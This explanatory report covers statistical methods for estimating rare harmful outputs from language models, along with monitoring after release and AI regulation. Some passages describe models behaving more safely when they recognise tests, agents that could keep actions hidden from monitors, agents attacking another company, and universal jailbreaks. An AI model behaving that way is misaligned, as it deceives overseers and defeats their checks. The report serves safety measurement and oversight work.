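The tests described so far send each request once. That is enough for a classifier, which normally gives the same result each time for the same text. But the language model behind it generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and then answer it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often five small open models gave harmful answers, though their developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They gave the models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without using jailbreaks. They first collected one "greedy" answer per query, for which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and then drew 10,000 answers per query at random. A language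 model acting as judge scored how much each answer would help a malicious user, and answers above a fixed score counted as harmful.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with a harmful answer within 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

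For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of queries with a harmful answer rose from five to about 230. The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but no longer did after 1,000 samples per query.

### Rare answers and rare queries

Two models with the same failure rate can fail in different ways. One may have a tiny chance of giving a harmful answer to any request, while the other gives harmful answers only to a few rare requests, but does so every time.

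Each query therefore has its own failure probability r, the share of answers that would be harmful if someone asked it endlessly. The overall failure rate is the average of r over the operational profile. To estimate this average, a developer must measure very small values of r and find out how many queries have a large r. Researchers have developed separate methods for these two tasks.

### Importance sampling

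Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 times. A developer who draws 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Importance sampling avoids missing them by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and A(x) the probability that the altered one does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. From k answers by the altered model, the estimate is

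$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{A(x_i)}\, h(x_i).$$

The fraction P/A is the likelihood ratio. If the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 250 of the 500 answers are harmful and all have this ratio, they add up to 250/5,000, or 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

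The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, because A cancels out:

$$\sum_x A(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{A(x)}\,h(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = r.$$

The only condition is that the altered model must have some chance of giving every harmful answer that the original could give.

A single estimate can still be far off. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{k}\left[\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{A(x)}\,h(x) - r^2\right],$$

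which becomes large when the altered model rarely gives some harmful answer that makes up much of r. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with probability 5 in 100,000. The altered model gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000. A sample of 500 has a 99.5% chance of containing none of the second kind, and the estimate is then about half the true value. In the other 0.5% of cases, one such answer appears with a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times too high. These two errors average out, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get the low figure. Nothing in the sample would warn of the problem, since the 250 or so harmful answers of the first kind all agree with one another.

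Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, require an altered model to produce the failure often and to cover all the answers that contribute to the failure's probability. These requirements conflict because a stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes them less like the original model's.

Angell and colleagues make their altered models by weakening the original model's tendency to refuse. They then bring the altered model closer to the original, partly by blending the two models' probabilities so that no answer becomes impossible. They choose the strength of the alteration by using a tenth of the queries to find the setting whose estimates should vary least.

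### How accurate the estimates are

With 1,000 answers per query from the altered model, the estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling of 10,000 answers from the original. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also tested it on 20 innocent but leading questions for each of two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts. On these questions it was never less accurate than plain sampling, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer fault.

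Brute-force sampling can confirm these estimates only when the probability is not too low. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 answers include none, and the comparison left out queries for which brute force found none. Even 10 harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower. The estimate for one query to Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling. It could be correct, or the altered model could have missed harmful answers.

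*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B and found larger errors. It used 1,024 samples per run and averaged five runs for each kind of request.

| Kind of request | Probability by brute force | Error of importance sampling | Error of Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% |
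| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

This comparison calls for some caution because Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. In their rerun, the altered model gave harmful answers in only 0.4% to 2.3% of samples, about as often as the original, so the alteration hardly worked. The failures were also not very rare, so plain sampling with the same budget would have done as well as either method, with typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%.

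Liu and colleagues draw all their samples from the unaltered model. They start many answers at once and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They copy the likeliest ones, dividing their statistical weight among the copies, and drop some of the others, so that the total weight stays the same. This estimate is also unbiased. On a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the better versions of the method gave an average over 40 runs that was within 5% of the brute-force value. But the spread between runs was larger than the estimate, and even the best version needed about half as many samples as brute force.

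Liu and colleagues' method has an advantage when a developer changes its definition of harm after testing. They lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000, and recalculated the estimates from the old samples. The importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model had been designed to produce only the worst stories. The best versions of their method were within about 3% of the true value.

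This research is only a few years old. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem, estimating the probability that a random input makes a model produce one particular token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continued that work on tiny models, for probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They report that methods that search for inputs that produce the token often find none for the rarest tokens, and so estimate the probability as zero. The best method depends on how bad each kind of error is. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they would be in a safety case, a method that tends to overestimate performs best.

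### What rewording a query does

Even an accurate value of r applies only to the query's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each (it refused to reword the other four), without trying to get past any safeguard. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability with the worst rewording rose from about 1 in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

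The worst rewordings did draw harmful answers more often than the original queries, although picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the effect. For 100 queries, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each wording from the original models. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original queries got at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

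A developer therefore can't make up for a small set of queries by measuring each one precisely. As with the 3,000 prompts that had 100 variants each, a test of 3,000 queries may rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000, even if the developer knows that r is zero for every query tested. To rule out lower rates, the developer needs more queries or an assumption about the untested ones.

### Forecasting the worst queries

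*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, makes such an assumption. It starts from the observation that the failure probabilities of the test queries contain more information than a count of failures. For example, if the worst of 100 queries fails once in a million times and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000, the worst of 100,000 will probably fail even more often.

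They forecast it in four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

In symbols, the line is

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

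and setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score of the worst query among n:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many draws follows one of three known patterns. With one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel pattern here but do not prove that it applies.

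On this line, each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by the same factor. The invented figures above give a factor of 1.5, since the exponent goes from −6 to −4:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

The hypothetical chatbot receives 100,000 dangerous requests a year, so after testing 1,000 requests the developer would expect the worst request of the year to have about a 1.7% chance of getting a harmful answer. The forecast is sensitive to the last measurement. If that measurement had been 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would be about 0.3%.

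From the fitted tail, Jones and colleagues calculate three quantities:

- The **worst-query risk** is the highest failure probability among n queries.
- The **behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.
- The **aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if each of the n queries gets one answer, or $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$.

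The aggregate risk is closest to what a failure-rate threshold limits. If no single request has a large failure probability, a chatbot exactly at the threshold would have an aggregate risk of about 63% a year.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each. In most tests, a "failure" meant that the tested model gave one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, because the probability of a fixed sentence can be calculated without sampling any answers. They fitted the tail using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the values for up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for aggregate risk. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

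The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

| Quantity | Average error, tail fit | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 times | 240 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 330 times |

The tail fit underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. The bell curve did badly because its shape is determined by the many ordinary queries, which provide little information about the few dangerous ones.

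These are good forecasts for quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, but an error of a factor of 20 is large for a safety case. If the chatbot's developer forecast an aggregate risk of 5% a year and the true risk were 20 times higher, it would be close to 100%, and the failure rate would be above the threshold. Jones and colleagues do not give uncertainty ranges for their forecasts, although they suggest doing so as a next step. Their longest extrapolations cover about three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody has checked that.

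The forecasts were much closer in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers drew real answers and counted those that contained a key term. The worst-query forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. But the failures in that test were common enough to show up in samples of 100 to 500 answers per query, which makes forecasting easier.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a fixed sentence because sampling answers for every query takes a lot of compute. This measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Importance sampling could estimate the probability of *any* harmful answer with a moderate amount of compute.

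Angell and colleagues took a step in this direction. They divided their 7,725 reworded queries at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for use after release. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The predictions matched the held-out queries well, but this test was easier than a real release would be. Each original query had 25 rewordings, so if the researchers split the rewordings individually, nearly every held-out query had another rewording of the same original in the evaluation set. They also used the observed distribution directly, without fitting a tail, so the formula assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one already seen.

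### From test queries to real use

Both methods estimate failure rates only for queries like the ones they were given. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they do not study attackers who adapt. If the developer's test set lacks some kind of request that makes up 1% of real dangerous requests and gets a harmful answer 1 time in 100, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the hypothetical threshold, and fitting a curve to the test set would not reveal it. Jones and colleagues suggest taking queries from past use or a small trial release. This would help with ordinary users but less with people who look for failures on purpose.

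The estimates also come from systems simpler than today's frontier products. Angell and colleagues used small open models. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) demonstrated another sampling method only on a tiny model that writes children's stories. They say that applying it to industrial models will take much further technical work. Jones and colleagues tested commercial models, but those date from 2024.

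Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, both to alter the model and to calculate the likelihood ratios. Developers have this access to their own models, so the requirement mainly hinders outside assessors, who could use black-box methods instead. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare events of increasing severity. For example, a probability of 1 in a million is the product of six steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10, and estimating each step takes far fewer samples than estimating the full probability directly.

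When a product has several safeguards, the developer could count an answer as a failure only if it is harmful and gets past the output classifier. The formula stays the same, but the altered model now has to produce harmful answers that the classifier misses. An altered model that only refuses less often may produce thousands of blatantly harmful answers that the classifier would block.

### Long agent tasks

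Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. Many AI systems now work as agents, which take a long series of actions and react to the results. The researchers extend their formula to conversations by multiplying the likelihood ratios of all the turns, and they propose simulating the user's side, but they did not test this extension.

The multiplication can make the estimate useless. Suppose the logarithm of each turn's likelihood ratio follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other turns. After t turns, k samples are worth only about

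$$\frac{k}{e^{t/4}}$$

samples of equal weight. For one turn this hardly matters. For ten turns, the developer needs about 12 times as many samples for the same precision, and for 50 turns about 270,000 times as many. It could use the altered model only at the start of the task and let the original finish, which stops the ratios from spreading further. But a failure that depends on a rare decision late in the task would then be as hard to observe as before.

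Jones and colleagues studied something closer to agents' decisions, using multiple-choice questions on, for example, whether a model would resist a shutdown. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to set up a model for its product, and forecast how often a prompt would make the model prefer the misaligned option. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. They caution that a model's answer to such a question may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

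### Models that behave differently when tested

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure on the test prompts. If a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves more safely in tests, drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for this difference. Suppose the model takes a harmful action once in a million times when the setting looks artificial and once in 1,000 times when it looks real. The altered copy used for sampling might take that action often in the test, but the likelihood ratios would scale the estimate back to one in a million.

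Extreme value forecasting has the same weakness, because the dangerous prompts are the ones that look real to the model, and the test set contains none of them. Prompts copied from real conversations help if the model can't distinguish them from live ones. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because the developer also has to imitate the files, websites and people the agent deals with.

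### Errors by the automatic judge

Nobody can read millions of answers, so all these methods rely on a program to decide which ones are harmful. If r is the true failure rate, f the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags and m the share of harmful ones it misses, the reported rate is

$$(1-m)\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose the judge never misses a harmful answer but wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000.

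| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.01 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | none |

If the judge wrongly flags about 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, a system that exactly meets the hypothetical threshold of 1 in 100,000 would appear to fail about 100 times too often, and so would a system that never fails. For the reported rate to be within 10% of the true rate at that threshold, the judge could wrongly flag at most about one harmless answer in a million.

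The repeated-sampling results give some idea of how often the StrongREJECT judge makes this mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1 answer in 1,000 at random, nearly every query would have shown a "harmful" answer within 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B only 17.9% did, so random errors on that model's answers can't be much more frequent than 1 in 50,000. But for Llama-3.1-8B, an error rate of about 1 in 7,400 could produce the entire 74% without a single harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors may affect their estimates.

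False alarms can distort estimates more in importance sampling. Suppose the original model nearly always refuses and the altered model refuses half the time. An ordinary refusal then has a likelihood ratio of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 answers as a failure, that adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, this single mistake makes the estimate about 40 times too high.

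People can correct the judge's false alarms by reading the answers it flags. Suppose the developer draws a million answers from the original model, 10 of which are harmful, and the judge flags eight of those along with about 1,000 harmless ones. After reading all the flagged answers, reviewers would count eight failures in a million, close to the true 10. With importance sampling, they can start with the flagged answers that have the largest likelihood ratios, because these affect the estimate most.

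Reviewing flagged answers doesn't recover the two harmful ones that the judge missed. They are among the 999,000 unflagged answers, and someone who reads 10,000 of these at random has about a 2% chance of finding at least one of them. The developer can instead measure how often the judge misses answers that experts already know to be harmful, and the altered model can supply plenty of these. The measured miss rate applies to the original model only if these test answers resemble the harmful answers it gives. If the judge recognises plain instructions but not instructions in code or in a rare language, testing it only on plain ones will underestimate how often it misses harmful answers.

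The reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the judge. To tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, they need to know whether the instructions work. A fluent but useless answer may look more dangerous than a terse, correct one. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm without being detected, and neither the judge nor the reviewers would then count it.

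## How do operators and regulators check reliability in use?

Before release, the developer of the hypothetical chatbot has to guess which dangerous requests people will send. Once the chatbot is in use, the developer can count those requests and the classifier's misses, and compare both with the figures in its risk model. It can't test the model by waiting for attacks. The developer tolerates one mass-casualty attack per 10,000 years, and even if the true risk were a hundred times higher, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without an attack.

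### What the operator can count

Misses are the most direct evidence, but with 100,000 dangerous requests a year, a classifier that just meets the threshold of one in 100,000 produces only about one miss a year. Near misses are more frequent. Suppose the developer relies on an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier in series, with failure rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. About 100 of the year's dangerous requests get past the first two safeguards, and the output classifier stops about 99 of those, which count as near misses.

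That makes about 25 near misses a quarter. If the developer investigates whenever a quarter has 38 or more, it will investigate needlessly in about 1% of quarters. If the underlying rate of near misses doubles, the developer has a more than 95% chance of noticing within a quarter. If the misses themselves doubled, from one a year to two, the change could take years to detect.

A fall in near misses can also mean that a safeguard has become less reliable. If the output classifier starts missing half of what reaches it, near misses fall from 99 a year to 50 while real misses rise from one to 50. A developer that watched only the near misses would think its safeguards had improved.

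The threshold depends on the number and kind of demands, but the developer counts most of them from the classifier's own flags. If the classifier doesn't recognise a new kind of dangerous request, that request will be counted neither as a demand nor as a miss.

Some assumptions of the risk model can be checked with evidence from outside the product. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever their price falls below what a novice attacker might spend. A falling price would suggest that bypassing the safeguards now takes less effort than assumed in the risk model.

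Other assumptions are hard to check because the safeguard changes the outcome. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts could review each decision of a self-driving car's safety monitor, using a log of the sensor data, driving conditions and software version. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the analysts can't tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary, so they have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. Similarly, a chatbot developer that blocks a request never learns whether the person would have carried out an attack, so it can't use blocked requests to estimate c, the chance that a missed request leads to an attack.

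### Deciding when to act

One miss in the first month might be bad luck or the first sign of a serious weakness. Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the developer weigh the evidence as it arrives instead of waiting for a fixed date.

The developer compares two possibilities: the classifier misses one request a year, as the threshold allows, or ten. After t years and k misses, it calculates how much more probable this record would be at ten a year than at one, and takes the logarithm:

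$$\ln \frac{10^k e^{-10t}}{e^{-t}} = k \ln 10 - 9t.$$

Each miss raises the score by 2.3, and each month without one lowers it by 0.75. If the developer accepts about a 5% chance of each kind of error, it acts when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and concludes that the classifier is still within the threshold when the score falls to −2.94.

| Misses so far | "Act now" if they all occur within | "Still within the threshold" after |
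|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 119 days |
| 1 | – | 213 days |
| 2 | 67 days | 306 days |
| 3 | 161 days | 400 days |

"Still within the threshold" means only that the record fits a rate of one miss a year much better than a rate of ten. A classifier with three misses a year could be judged either within the threshold or over it.

The classifier may also deteriorate the day after it passes, so the developer has to keep watching. Engineers do this with a control chart, which tracks a measurement over time and triggers an alarm when it crosses a set limit. For rare events, a simple limit is two misses within w years of each other. If misses occur independently at a rate of λ a year, the average time until the alarm is

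$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1 - e^{-\lambda w}}\right).$$

The table shows how often each rule gives a false alarm when the classifier exactly meets its threshold, and how long it takes on average to respond when the miss rate is higher.

| Act after | One false alarm every | Delay at 10 times the threshold | Delay at 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| any miss | 1 year | 37 days | 4 days |
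| two misses within 90 days | 5.6 years | 76 days | 7 days |
| two misses within 30 days | 14 years | 102 days | 7 days |
| two misses within 7 days | 54 years | 246 days | 8 days |

At ten times the threshold, the risk of a mass-casualty attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. Over a 102-day delay, the chatbot therefore adds a risk of about 2.8 in 10,000, nearly three times what the developer tolerates in a year. Acting on every miss reduces this to about 1 in 10,000 but causes one false alarm a year. If a false alarm takes a few days to investigate, the developer should probably accept one a year.

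OpenAI introduced time limits for raising and handling monitoring alerts during its training runs in August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

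A rule to pause in cases of doubt depends on a low false-alarm rate. If monitors checked 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly escalated one in 10,000, staff would have to resolve ten false alarms every day, each within half an hour. They might then start to dismiss real alarms.

### Failures that nobody notices

A control chart includes only the misses that someone catches. If the developer catches one in ten, a classifier at ten times its threshold produces one caught miss a year, the same as a compliant classifier would if the developer caught every miss. The rule of two misses within 30 days would then take about 14 years to trigger.

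If the developer catches a share d of all misses and has caught k of them, its best estimate of the total is k/d. If it has caught none in a year, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/d a year. That limit is 6 a year if it catches half of all misses and 300 if it catches 1%. If d could be zero, there is no limit, so the developer needs to know d before it can use the number of misses caught to set an upper limit on the true rate.

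Reading conversations at random hardly helps when misses are so rare, but comparing the results of two separate ways of finding them can give an estimate of the total. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 20 misses, outside researchers report 15, and five are on both lists. The monitor found a third of the misses that the researchers found. If it also found a third of all misses, there were 60, of which 30 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations this way. But if both methods tend to find the same obvious misses, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

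The detection rate can also drop to zero for some failures. *The Straits Times* reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began a broad review in July 2026. Any incident count from before that review was probably too low.

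### Correcting the system before the risk exceeds the tolerance

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer doesn't wait for real attackers to reveal a weakness. It follows three policies:

1. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T.
2. After release, its red team keeps attacking the safeguards, sometimes for months. A bounty programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks could do the same job.
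3. If the results predict that the risk will exceed T, the developer corrects this within a month. It improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

The month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which novices begin their attempts at different times and then a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk rises gradually because an attack takes time even with an unguarded assistant. With the example's parameters, the risk crosses T three months after the jailbreak appears.

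If correction takes one month, the developer has two months to notice the jailbreak. A red team that finds it after ten weeks is too late, even if the developer then corrects it within a month.

The three-month deadline also depends on assumptions that may be too favourable. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start, but news of a working jailbreak could quickly attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release, so that they know whether they can meet the deadline.

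Some harms happen too fast for this approach, such as those that someone with a universal jailbreak could cause within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. A cyberattack could be one if a few answers are enough to produce working malicious code. The developer would then need safeguards that hold from the first day, or would have to restrict the dangerous ability to vetted users in advance. An AI agent that attacks other systems by itself may leave even less time, so a developer has to be able to stop it within minutes.

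### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the harm from an undiscovered weakness by giving the chatbot to a few users first and expanding only as evidence accumulates. The size of each step can follow from a statistical bound. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has handled $t_0$ demands without failing has a chance of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of doing the same for the next t. If the developer wants this chance to be at least C, the next stage can have at most

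$$t = t_0\,\frac{1-C}{C}$$

demands. At 95%, each stage can be only a nineteenth as large as the whole record so far. Growing from 1,000 dangerous requests to 100,000 would then take 90 stages. At 50%, the record can double each time and seven stages are enough, but each stage has an even chance of a miss.

With prior evidence of reliability, operators can expand use in larger steps. Salako and Muhammad cite "confidence bootstrapping", in which researchers use conservative Bayesian inference to set the stages of a self-driving car's release. The car drives little at first, and each safe period raises the guaranteed chance that the next one will also be safe. After 83,000 requests without a failure, the chatbot's assessor with 90% prior confidence could guarantee an 88% chance that the classifier blocks all of the next 100,000. The formula for an observer without prior knowledge gives 45%.

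Both calculations assume that later users resemble earlier ones. Car makers can stay close to this assumption by expanding from one city to similar ones. But a chatbot developer that starts with vetted companies may see hardly any attackers until it opens the product to everyone, so a first stage without failures is weak evidence about the last stage.

### Whether evidence survives an update

After any change to a classifier, its old record may no longer be good evidence of its reliability. According to Salako and Muhammad, researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars whose software changes. An assessor can use the old version's safe operation as evidence about the new one if she can justify some confidence that the change was an improvement.

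For the chatbot, suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old classifier meets the threshold and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so before testing the new classifier, she can be at least 85% confident that it meets the threshold.

The doubts accumulate with each update. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that retrains its classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. Even if the assessor is 99.9% sure that each daily update does no harm, a year of updates could add 36.5 percentage points of doubt and reduce the confidence she can guarantee from 95% to 58.5%. The developer therefore needs new tests as well as its past record.

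The developer can quickly rerun its old test requests, but if it has trained the classifier on them, passing the tests no longer shows how the classifier would handle other requests. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues therefore trains on red-team requests only through the same patching process it uses for real jailbreaks.

### How regulators check nuclear plants, aircraft and cars

Regulators in older industries check both the risk model and what happens in operation. When a US nuclear operator wants to base a licensing decision on a risk model, it has independent experts review the model first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also keeps its own inspectors at every plant.

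The NRC publishes performance indicators for each reactor, with limits that work like those on a control chart. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year). More than three shutdowns lead to closer inspection, and the limits for more serious categories are six and 25. A reactor that averages one shutdown a year would exceed the first limit by chance about 2% of the time. Operators must also report certain events by telephone within hours and in writing within 60 days. The NRC can order a plant to shut down.

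Aviation workers in the EU must report certain incidents within 72 hours, including many in which nobody was hurt. The law protects them from punishment for honest mistakes, because regulators would otherwise hear about fewer near misses. Regulators can ground an aircraft type that proves dangerous, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within about four seconds. The US regulator had delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees.

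US regulators of self-driving cars rely more on reports filed after incidents. Companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, which can order recalls. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to a $500,000 fine, which hurt its business far less than the suspension did.

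### What AI developers have to report

None of the three main laws in the table requires a developer to state a failure rate for its safeguards.

| Rules | Who sees the data | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | the EU's AI Office | restriction or withdrawal of the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | the public sees the safety framework; the state's emergency office sees incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | fines of up to $1 million per violation |
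| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | the public sees the safety framework; a new state office sees incident reports | fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order changes. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice promise to define measurable levels of risk and to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They can define these levels by what a model can do, so they don't have to give a probability of harm or a miss rate.

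The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. In California the limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and in New York it will be 72 hours. But these laws mostly define incidents by serious harm or a loss of control. If the hypothetical classifier missed 50 requests in a year and none led to an attack, the developer would probably have nothing to report, even though the classifier's miss rate would be 50 times the threshold.

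Coverage also depends on where a failure happens. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the EU's rules generally exclude internal research models and pre-market tests. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet both sets of rules, covers its released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent human oversight.

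Some states are moving towards outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced OpenAI's support for two California bills that the legislature had passed and sent to the governor. AB 1405 would set up a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence, and SB 813 would let the state designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Auditors could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but if the framework contains no failure rate, they have no figure to measure the safeguard against.

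### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before starting or continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

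*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the main checks. A colleague who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors would get enough access to verify the safety case, and the company would publish its findings after serious incidents.

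These are real powers to stop a run, but they belong to the company. The proposal also covers only training, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it.

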